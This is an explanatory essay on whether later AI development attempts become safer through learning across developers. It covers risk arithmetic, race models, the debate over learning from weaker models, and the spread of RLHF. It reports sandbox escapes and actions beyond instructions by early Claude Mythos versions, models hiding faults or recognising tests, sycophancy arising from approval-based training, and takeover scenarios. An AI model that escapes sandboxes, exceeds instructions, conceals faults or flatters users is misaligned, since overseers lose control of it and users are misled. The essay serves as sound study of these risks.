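# Learning across AI developers and whether later attempts become safer

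## What it would take for later attempts to be safer

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models, and one of them releases a stronger model every few months. Some researchers think a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe, either by pursuing goals its developer never intended and escaping human control or by giving a malicious user the means to make a weapon. If one company can build such a model, others will probably follow. Each attempt would carry its own risk, so the total risk depends a good deal on whether later attempts are safer than the first.

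The tenth model may be no safer than the first, even though people learn from mistakes. The company that builds it may never have heard of the earlier mistakes, or may have heard of them and changed nothing, and the model will almost certainly be more powerful than the first.

An *attempt* is one training or deployment of an AI system capable enough that its failure could be catastrophic. Training counts because developers use new models heavily inside the company before releasing them to customers. The *failure chance per attempt* is the probability that an attempt ends in catastrophe, given that no earlier one did. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, uses a similar measure based on time. Its hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened before. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives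 a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The paper also separates the danger of having a model in the world, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Counting attempts captures the danger of training better than the danger of long use.

Developers differ in how careful they are. A *late adopter* is a developer that takes up a safety practice long after the first developer to use it, or never does. The *adoption gap* is the difference between the best safety practice in use anywhere and what the typical developer does. When one company invents a better safety technique, the gap immediately widens, even though no other company's models have become more dangerous. It narrows only as other developers copy the technique. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and that others can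 learn from.

### How a lesson gets from one developer to another

If a developer discovers that its model hides mistakes under certain conditions, other developers may read about it in a paper or in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Staff who change employers also take unpublished knowledge with them, including which remedies failed.

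Lessons can also pass between developers through outside evaluators and vendors who work with several of them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off the final text. An evaluator on such terms can probably take its methods to the next developer more easily than its findings. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. Anthropic reported that its June 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5, had the best result yet seen on it. Developers can use a shared benchmark to see how their models compare with others, even if it does not show them how to improve.

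Industry bodies let companies share privately what they would not publish. Only law can compel disclosure from developers that don't want to take part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

However a lesson spreads, it makes later attempts safer only if someone finds the problem and discloses it, other developers adopt a remedy, and the remedy still works on a stronger model.

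Problems can go unnoticed for a long time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a gap in safeguards against biological weapons lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and Anthropic gave a public account of it in August. Tests can also miss what they are meant to find. In a 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR warned that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may have weakened the results. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Problems also become harder to find as models get stronger. In *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Axios (2026) quoted the company's admission that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

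Companies also keep safety findings to themselves for more ordinary reasons. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* lists lack of time, the effort of publishing and the fear that a finding could help attackers. It also notes that makers of driverless cars are reluctant to share crash data with competitors. Its evidence about AI companies is more limited and comes from current and former employees, who say that some safety research stays unpublished, partly because of concern about public relations.

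Adopting a remedy costs money and sometimes delays a release. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each company gains from arriving earlier and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. This gives companies a reason to avoid remedies that slow them down, so remedies that cost little or that customers like should spread faster.

The last step is the hardest to check in advance. Anthropic's researchers have deliberately trained misaligned models (ones with goals their developer does not want). They found that small changes to the company's normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that Claude Mythos Preview, the company's April 2026 model, is much more capable than the models in those experiments, which significantly limits confidence that the finding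 applies to it. Researchers disagree about how often lessons still apply after such a jump in capability. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some take comfort in progress having come in small increments.

Losses at the four steps compound. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about a quarter of lessons would get through all four.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

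Write p₁ for the failure chance of the first attempt, p₂ for the second, and so on. The chance of surviving n attempts is the product

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus that product. The cases below all start from a failure chance of 10% and run for 20 attempts. They assume that attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not alter the odds of another except through the learning that each case specifies. Every figure is illustrative; nobody has measured a failure chance of this kind.

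| Case | Failure chance at the tenth attempt | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns | 10% | about 88% |
| Each attempt cuts the chance by 20% | 1.3% | about 40% |
| Ten attempts by learners, ten by developers who stay at 10% | 1.3% for the learners, 10% for the others | about 78% |
| Each attempt cuts the chance by 20%, but greater capability multiplies it by 1.3 | 14% | about 96% |

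Without learning, each attempt carries a 10% risk, so the chance of surviving 20 attempts is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%. If learning instead makes each attempt one fifth less risky than the one before, the total risk over 20 attempts is about 40%. It would still be about 40% after a thousand attempts, because the risk per attempt shrinks so quickly. The first five attempts alone carry a risk of about 30%, which later improvements cannot reduce.

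In the mixed case, the learners improve with each attempt of their own, while the other ten developers do not improve. Those ten alone create a 65% chance of catastrophe, so the total could not fall below that even if the learners became perfectly safe at once. If the two groups alternated and the learners drew lessons from all earlier attempts, the total would fall only from 78% to about 74%. Beyond a certain point, the leaders' progress matters less than whether late adopters, which the industry does have, take up what the leaders know.

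Independence is a strong assumption, because most developers use some of the same methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In the opposite extreme, where all 20 developers relied on one technique with a 10% chance of failure that either worked for everybody or failed for everybody, the total risk across the 20 attempts would be 10%, not 88%, and a safe first attempt would prove the rest safe too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines a related question, whether different safety techniques fail independently or share their failures. Shared failures weaken several layers of protection around a single model, because all the layers can fail together. Across a series of attempts, they make it less likely that at least one disaster happens, because the disasters tend to occur together.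 This benefit disappears if the shared flaw appears only in stronger models, since early successes would then be little evidence that later attempts are safe.

### Better practice against greater capability

The last row of the table drops the assumption that the models stay the same. Better practice multiplies the failure chance by 0.8 at each attempt and greater capability multiplies it by 1.3, so the chance rises by 4% each time (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). It starts at 10% and reaches about 21% at the twentieth attempt. The total, 96%, is worse than in the case where nobody learned and the models stood still. To keep the chance level, practice would have to cut it by 23% at each attempt. The multipliers cannot hold forever, since a factor of 1.3 without better practice would push the chance past 100% at the tenth attempt. But the example shows how developers could get better at safety while their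 models become less safe.

Anthropic drew the same distinction in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It called the model its best-aligned release so far on essentially every dimension it could measure, but judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but is hired for harder climbs, where the extra danger can outweigh the extra care. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, its work is harder for people to follow, and its users are tempted to watch it less.

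Anthropic's own ratings of the risk from misaligned models have risen, as the last row of the table would suggest. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By April the rating was very low but higher than for previous models, and in August it became "low". These are a developer's verbal judgements of itself, and nobody can convert them into values of p. Anthropic attributes the August change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents, so part of the rise may reflect better knowledge of a danger that already existed. Meanwhile, the models' behaviour in tests has both worsened and improved. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview on alignment. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved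 Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) reported that the November model was better at finding software flaws but broke out of its sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, less often in controlled tests.

Gan's model shows why the pace of attempts matters as well as their number. In it the hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best model, h is the danger of having such a model, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. At full speed, AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. By the end of that time safety knowledge has reduced the hazard to about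 a fifth of its level without such research. Even so, three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months, because capability climbs so steeply there. The model puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% at this speed. A common rule that stretched the same progress over 69 months would lower it to about 4%. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The mechanism is plausible without them. Safety knowledge takes months to build up and to pass between companies, so 20 attempts crowded into two years leave far less time for learning than 20 spread over ten.

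### Why the lessons must come from near misses

The worst kind of AI catastrophe would leave nobody able to learn from it and try again, whereas after a plane crash investigators can study the wreck and manufacturers can change the next plane. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* restates the argument that developers must therefore succeed on their first attempt at a dangerous level of capability. Anything that lowers the chance of failure has to come from near misses and lesser failures.

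Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview were involved in several near misses. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down every other user's similar jobs as well. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, and adjusted its training several times in response. It considers the final model greatly improved but not free of this behavior. Near misses did therefore change practice within one company. Anthropic also wrote that it had not known how risky these versions were when it started using them, partly because its automated tests could not easily imitate long sessions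 on networked computers.

How much developers can learn this way depends on whether warnings come before disasters. A research plan on Anthropic's alignment blog rests on the hope that if an early system were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. Developers would get no such warning from a model that could hide its faults until nobody could stop it.

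The absence of catastrophe, by contrast, is weak evidence of learning. In the example above, developers who learn nothing have a 35% chance of getting through ten attempts without a catastrophe, compared with 63% for developers who cut the danger by a fifth each time. Ten safe attempts would therefore less than double the odds that developers are learning. The number of near misses is also ambiguous, because it rises both when models become more dangerous and when developers look harder for them. Better evidence comes from what one company changed after hearing of another's near miss, and whether the same fault then became rarer in its own models.

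## Arguments for and against expecting developers to learn from each other

People who study AI risk disagree about how much one developer's experience can help the next. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a careful company can lead its competitors to become more careful too. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks weaker models reveal many problems early enough for people to study them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the subject, think lessons from earlier models will fail at the one attempt where failure is irreversible. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and their co-authors have built formal models in which developers take more risk when safety becomes cheaper. Several of these views are compatible because they concern different steps between finding a fault and building a safer model.

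### The race to the top

Anthropic wants to "ignite a race to the top on safety", according to the company values in its *Making AI systems you can rely on*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this should work. Competitors can adopt technical methods once Anthropic has published them. Responsible practices attract talented people, so other companies match those practices to compete for recruits. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. If this works, a company that builds a dangerous technology can still leave the world safer than it would have been without that company.

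Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. Many candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and Amodei asks those who accept an offer to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure. The account is plausible, but Amodei has a stake in its being true, and a company can be interested in a practice for years without adopting it. The pressure also works only on practices that recruits can see, such as a published policy, and not on how carefully a company reads its monitoring logs.

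Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. In a public conversation published in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that other companies had often, though not always, followed Anthropic's lead, and that Anthropic had sometimes followed theirs. By September 2026 he thought example alone was too slow. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others, which would hardly be necessary if competition were enough. In November Amodei noted that a White House accord had since advocated similar steps across the industry. This sequence fits a race to the top, but it does not show that Anthropic's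 example caused the accord.

The best reply is that pressure to be safer exists but does not ensure that every developer acts safely. *Don't rely on a race to the top* observes that when customers find a model untrustworthy, its developer hurries to fix it, and competitors with the same fault then have to hurry too. But every relevant developer has to adopt practices that are safe enough, which the essay calls the adoption problem. It notes that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Developers who never improve can account for most of the total danger, as the arithmetic of repeated attempts showed, so the slowest company matters more than the average one. The essay therefore argues for combining the race to the top with measures that raise the minimum level of safety.

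Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic complaint that Amodei asserts, but hardly argues, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model safe, the leading company can pass on good habits but not a solution.

### Handing over a finished method

A more ambitious hope is that the leading developer will solve alignment once and give the solution to everyone else. It would build a model not quite capable enough to be fatal, work out how the model was misaligned, fix the problem and publish the fix. Later developers could then skip the most dangerous part of the learning. In Christiano's version, aligned systems could themselves speed up alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations of the danger, so that preventing disaster would not depend on a single dramatic act.

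Whether other developers would use a safety method depends largely on the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calls this cost the safety tax. If the tax is high, the leading developer may have to offer others something in return for using the method. The paper cites a model by Eoghan Stafford and Trager in which a leader that is far enough ahead gains by sharing some of its technology with a rival, on condition that the rival leaves the race.

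Deployed AI systems may not become safer even if every developer learns of a better safety method. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems at low cost and tell every relevant company and government. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before, because each company has used the method to deploy a more capable model than it otherwise would have, and the added risk from that capability has offset the safety gain.

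### Learning from weaker systems

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) set out reasons to expect that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published within weeks, Christiano (2022) argues that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

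Christiano's case rests largely on progress being gradual. Developers keep training their models as capability rises, so no method has to go straight from working on a weak model to working on an overwhelmingly strong one. Yudkowsky worries that a model could hide its abilities until the right moment. Christiano answers that training favours models that do impressive things, so it would select against a model that held back. He argues that before any AI can invent a decisive new technology, others should already have done something slightly less impressive. He also expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

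Deception is the hardest case, because a model that has learned to deceive its developers can also hide its other faults. Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance, for instance by looking for it in models too weak to do much harm. He argues that solving it would let researchers see the other problems and work on them, and that failing to solve it would be fatal anyway, so the hidden problems hardly change the odds of survival.

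Events since 2022 partly support Christiano's argument. Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The near misses with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview were visible and caused no lasting harm, as Christiano's argument requires.

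Christiano thinks developers can learn from early failures, but he does not promise that they will. He concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder, even if it matters less for the science. He also doubts that any existing plan would work without major revision, and he expects little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones.

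One reply is that even a company that learned everything it could from its experiments would avoid only the failures somebody had thought to look for. Others might still appear, one at a time, after models had become dangerous. Progress might also stop being gradual if a model generated much better training data by playing against itself, a possibility raised in the discussion on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. If the first dangerous system came from a different kind of training, developers might have a couple of years, or no time at all, to learn its faults.

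### Why the lessons may fail when they matter

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development at the point where an AI becomes able to overpower its makers. They do not dispute that developers will learn a lot from weaker systems, but they deny that these lessons will carry over past that point.

1. Before that point, people can observe failures and correct them. After it, a failure is final.
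2. All experiments that people can survive and learn from take place Before.
3. An AI's mind is likely to change a good deal as it becomes superintelligent, and any successors it builds may have quite different internals.
4. Anyone who applies a lesson from Before therefore relies on a theory of how minds change. The first real test of that theory comes when the AI has a genuine chance to betray its makers.
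5. Theories about complicated systems often fail the first time the system runs in a fundamentally new environment.

Developers could try to get around the fourth premise by tricking a weaker model into believing that it had such a chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know whether the tricked model was in the same state of mind as one with a real opportunity. Assuming that it was would mean relying on the untested theory again.

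Near misses in weaker models are only weak evidence against this argument. Suppose that remedies found in one generation of models had worked in the next generation nine times out of ten. A believer in gradual progress would have expected that, but Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it too, because all of those models came Before. The record does little to distinguish the two views, which disagree only about what happens afterwards. Good behaviour by today's models is limited evidence for the same reason. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but maintains the claim in its title.

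Near misses can, however, partly test the theory in the fourth premise. With each new model, researchers can predict how a known fault will change as capability grows. If they kept getting this right, they would be extending a theory that had passed many tests, and relying on it for the last step would seem less of a leap. If their predictions failed even from one generation to the next, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case. Finding and fixing a fault in each generation, without predicting anything about the next, is a much weaker test of the theory.

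*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* also challenges the first premise, objecting to the idea of a single threshold. The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward until the top one explodes and kills everyone. The review argues that the book dwells on reactor and spacecraft accidents while omitting the successes, and that experience with AI so far does not suggest such a ladder. But all of that experience comes from the lower rungs. The objection is stronger if failures vary in severity. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned group of AI agents could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. People could recover from such a disaster, and the agents would have had a real opportunity to misbehave, which no laboratory test quite provides.

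Near misses on real networks are better evidence than failures in a simulation, but they come only from models that acted when they could be caught.

### When developers spend safety on taking more risk

Drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster, which economists call risk compensation. This usually offsets only part of the safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation argues that competition makes the effect stronger in AI, because a developer that uses a safety improvement to build a more capable model also gains on its rivals.

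In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show how total risk could even rise. They model two states racing to deploy a powerful technology, though much the same reasoning applies to companies. In each period, either side can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. The more capable version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, winning doesn't lower it, and losing lowers it by an amount between 0 and 1, which they call enmity. A side that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without any risk, so waiting has some value.

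In one of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3, one side starts a step ahead, and each side has a 25% chance per period of learning enough to move up a level. The weaker, better understood version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a side tries it. The example varies the risk of the most capable version, and the sides' behaviour changes when that risk is about 17% and again when it is about 20%. Putting these settings into the draft's equations gives the totals below.

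| Risk each time a side deploys its most capable version | What the two sides do | Total risk of disaster before the race ends |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | about 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both deploy the most capable version | about 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most capable version at once | about 17% |
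| 6% | Both deploy their most capable version at once | about 6% |

A safety improvement that cuts the risk of the most capable version from 22% to 16% therefore raises the total risk from about 4% to about 17%. Total risk rises when danger had been holding the racers back and the improvement is big enough to make them deploy more capable versions but too small to offset the risk this adds. Once the risk of the most capable version is below 17%, both sides already deploy everything they can, so any further improvement lowers the total. Greater enmity makes racers more reckless, but it also makes safety research more likely to help, because they would have deployed anyway.

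The example probably exaggerates the effect, because it allows only three levels of knowledge and so a small change in danger can completely switch a side's behaviour. Modeling Cooperation describes a related model by Trager, Emery-Xu and others in which total risk can also rise, but only if the safety improvement works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. A partial loss of the safety benefit is much more plausible, and even a complete loss requires less specific assumptions than an increase in risk. In the same model, late adopters that care little about safety may already be pushing performance as far as they can, so a safety method that they actually use makes them safer without tempting them to go further.

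Jensen and colleagues examine the cost of safety more directly. In their model each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety:

p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

In this model, p is performance and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster. X_p and X_s are the computing power used for each, and A and B are constants. α and β describe how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Multiplying both X_p and X_s by c multiplies s by c^(α − θβ).

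Suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 2, and the odds of safety start at 9 to 1 (a 10% chance of failure). A developer that quadruples both budgets halves those odds, which raises its chance of failure to about 18%. If θ were 0.5, the same expansion would lower the chance of failure to about 7%. A company that copies how a rival divides its spending but trains a much larger model may therefore end up less safe than the rival.

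The same model complicates the case for backing the careful company. Giving cheap computing power to a developer that is much more worried about safety than its competitors usually lowers the total risk, but giving it to one that is only somewhat more worried often raises the risk, because the race gets closer and every developer takes less care. A big enough subsidy to any single developer makes disaster very unlikely, because nobody else can compete and the winner can be careful without losing its lead. That result assumes that more capable AI does not bring a bigger reward, which seems doubtful for AI companies.

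*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper, models companies racing to build human-level AI. In the model, dividing the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects to end up worse off by reaching the goal. As the number of companies grew, each would have less to spend on applying lessons from the others.

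An informal argument reaches a similar conclusion. When researchers invent a safeguard that nobody has to use, cautious companies adopt it and slow down, while reckless companies carry on. The reckless ones pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their research. Eventually a reckless company leads the field, and safety research has helped to put it there. The weak point is the assumption that caution sets a company back enough to change who leads. Caution clearly sets companies back somewhat. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. But Anthropic still had a lead to give up, so its caution had not driven it out of the race. The argument is also weak for safeguards that make a product more reliable, since reckless companies want those too.

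### What each argument predicts about adoption

If Amodei is right, practices that recruits, customers or journalists can see should spread within months and reach most frontier developers before any law requires them. Practices hidden inside a company should spread more slowly. The adoption gap would open whenever one company introduced a new practice and would close as others adopted it.

Christiano's argument is mostly about when people discover faults. He expects faults to appear first in weaker models, early enough for researchers to find a remedy before stronger models need it. Because he also has doubts about institutions, his view allows for companies that know the remedy and do not use it. A long delay between a remedy's publication and its adoption would fit his view quite well, but a serious fault that had not appeared in any form in earlier models would not.

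Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on whether developers adopt each other's safety methods. They think the first system able to overpower its makers would probably defeat all the known methods, even if every developer had adopted them within a week. Their argument would be somewhat weaker if researchers repeatedly and correctly predicted, before training, which methods would still work after a large jump in capability.

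If the models of risk compensation are right, cheap methods will spread quickly and widely, but serious incidents will fall by less than the methods' test results suggest. The clearest sign would be a developer adopting a safeguard and then citing it as the reason for releasing a model it would otherwise have held back, or for granting a model wider permissions than it otherwise would have. If the informal argument is right, only companies that were already careful will adopt expensive methods, and the adoption gap will keep widening until someone makes those methods compulsory.

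## How two safety techniques spread: training on human feedback and misuse filters

RLHF makes an AI product better as well as safer. A misuse filter, a separate model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content such as help with biological weapons, mostly has commercial drawbacks, because it uses computing power and sometimes refuses harmless requests. Yet four developers had filters of some kind within about four months, less time than RLHF took to reach a fourth developer. If developers copied only what was profitable, RLHF should have spread quickly and filters slowly or not at all. But the filters differ widely in quality, and they do not prevent misuse of models that people download.

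### How training on human feedback works

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these judgements into a score that a computer can optimise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

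1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers fitted a second model, the reward model, to these rankings.
3. The researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first step.

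A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so each prompt yields many comparisons. The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and the researchers fit it by minimising

loss = −average of log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ).

Here y₁ is the answer people preferred, y₂ is the one they liked less, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in scores into a probability. If y₁ scores one point more than y₂, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game.

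In the third step, the researchers maximise

average of [ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(t).

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model from the first step. The constant β sets the price of drifting. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was loses about 0.23 points of reward. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text t, with a weight of γ, because the researchers found that RLHF otherwise made it worse at some standard language tasks.

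The penalty exists because the reward model only imitates human judgement, and it is most reliable on answers similar to those people have compared. A language model that drifts far enough can find strange answers that score well but that no person would like. The human judgements are also noisy, since the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

### From computer games to chatbots

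Training on human feedback began in a collaboration between two competitors, OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in a formula. People had to judge less than 1% of what the software did.

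OpenAI researchers applied the method to text in 2019, when they trained models to summarise articles and to continue a passage in a given style. A 2020 project produced better summaries. Ouyang and colleagues followed the method of both projects but used a much wider range of requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers. Their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The contractors preferred even a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion, which suggests that the technique helped users more than a hundredfold increase in size.

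That paper appeared in March 2022. Anthropic described an assistant trained with RLHF in April, and DeepMind described one called Sparrow in September. At the end of November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way as InstructGPT. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, and reported that it had collected more than a million human comparisons. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Alibaba described using RLHF on its Qwen models that September, and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used a simpler variant for a model it published in January 2024. Nearly five years passed between the use of RLHF on computer games and its use on a general assistant, and a fifth developer had adopted it within another 18 months.

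Open publication helped training on human feedback spread, because the papers gave the formulas, dataset sizes and instructions to contractors. Staff also moved between developers. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the 2017 paper's six authors, left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and a third, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and later to Anthropic. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and had joined Anthropic by the time the InstructGPT paper came out. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, in turn, took their definition of an aligned model, one that is helpful, honest and harmless, from a 2021 paper by Askell and others at Anthropic.

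Stanford researchers introduced direct preference optimisation, the variant DeepSeek used, in May 2023. When a model balances reward and drift as well as possible (leaving out the γ term), the reward of any answer equals β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. A developer can therefore put the first part into the reward model's loss and train the language model on the comparisons without building a reward model. This made the method much easier for small teams to use.

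But training on human feedback surely spread mainly for commercial reasons. Customers wanted a model that followed instructions, and after ChatGPT a developer without one hardly had a product. A safety technique that also makes a model easier to sell can spread without a law or industry body to promote it.

Developers have since added other methods to the 2022 recipe. From late 2022, Anthropic had models judge answers against written principles, which reduced the need for human raters. From 2024, developers increasingly used rewards based on checks a computer can make, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists human feedback, checkable rewards and grading by other models together. RLHF is now one of several parts of training and no longer accounts for most of the gains in reasoning.

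### Sycophancy, a fault that spread with the method

A model trained to win approval may learn to flatter. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance by exploiting its raters' quirks instead of improving its answers. Under the formulas above, if people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the language model learns to agree.

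In 2023 Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and other researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. They also found that in the human comparisons developers train on, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Because the companies had all copied the same training method, their assistants could develop the same fault without the companies copying each other's data.

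OpenAI had the best-known failure of this kind a year and a half later. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI uses these ratings in training.

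The lesson and a test for sycophancy had been public since 2023, but OpenAI acknowledged that its checks before release had included no specific test for it. Publication had spread the knowledge without changing what a leading company did before a launch. OpenAI's own accident had more effect. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and in August its *GPT-5* system card reported significant advances in reducing sycophancy.

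Other developers now measure the fault too. xAI ran the Anthropic researchers' test on Grok 4, in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. The suggestion lowered the model's accuracy by about 7%. xAI's main remedy was to add instructions to the start of every conversation. This takes little work, but it doesn't change the training that produced the fault. A test with one right answer is also weak evidence of whether a model will encourage a distressed person to do something rash, as the GPT-4o update did.

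This episode was a near miss rather than a catastrophe, though it may have harmed some users. It showed that a developer could make a model worse by training it harder on the signal the developer had chosen, and that the people giving the signal would not object. If a much more capable model learned to satisfy its overseers in this way, they might have no complaints to investigate.

### Whether RLHF has made a catastrophe less likely

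RLHF brings some clear improvements for a model of fixed ability. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what the prompt contains, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Raters can also reward a model for refusing to help with a weapon, and most later developers have trained refusals partly in this way. Researchers now at least have a practical way to teach a model preferences that nobody can state exactly. Before RLHF, they worried that they would have to write human values into a formula by hand.

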